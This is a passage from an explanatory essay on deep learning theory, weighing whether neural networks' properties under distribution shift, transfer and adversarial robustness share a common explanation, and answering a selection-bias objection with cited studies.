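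The same problem affects accuracy under distribution shift, since no classifier can do well if the labels can change arbitrarily. A theory would do better to explain the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy than to explain high shifted accuracy, because the relation holds closely across many classifiers and kinds of shift. It would also have to predict the exceptions to this relation, such as tissue images from a new hospital.

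### A list of successes

A sceptic could say that these properties seem to need a common explanation only because people listed only the ones that appeared. For example, researchers also wanted networks to resist tiny, malicious changes to their inputs, and ordinary training didn't produce that. Suppose researchers had hoped for 20 unrelated properties, each with a one-in-five chance of appearing. About four would appear on average, and anyone who saw only those four might look for a common cause that didn't exist.

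The objection weakens the case for a common cause but doesn't cast doubt on the individual measurements. It also applies less to lists that include failures. Barak's 2019 puzzles included vulnerability to adversarial examples, and Guo and colleagues' best-known finding was poor calibration.

"Robustness" also covers more than one property, so recording it as simply present or absent would be misleading. Zhao notes that a guarantee of robustness may require a threat model, which specifies what an attacker can change, and natural distribution shift doesn't provide one. In Taori and colleagues' survey, resistance to adversarial attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on new photographs.

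Adversarial robustness does about as well on the four tests as transfer does, except that ordinarily trained networks reliably lack it. Researchers can define it once they specify the allowed changes, the ordinary objective doesn't imply it, and adversarial training can raise it while lowering ordinary accuracy. A theory should therefore explain why ordinary training fails to produce it. Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features partly explains this. The claim that networks simply learn the concepts people have in mind would fit many of the networks' successes, but adversarial examples count against it.
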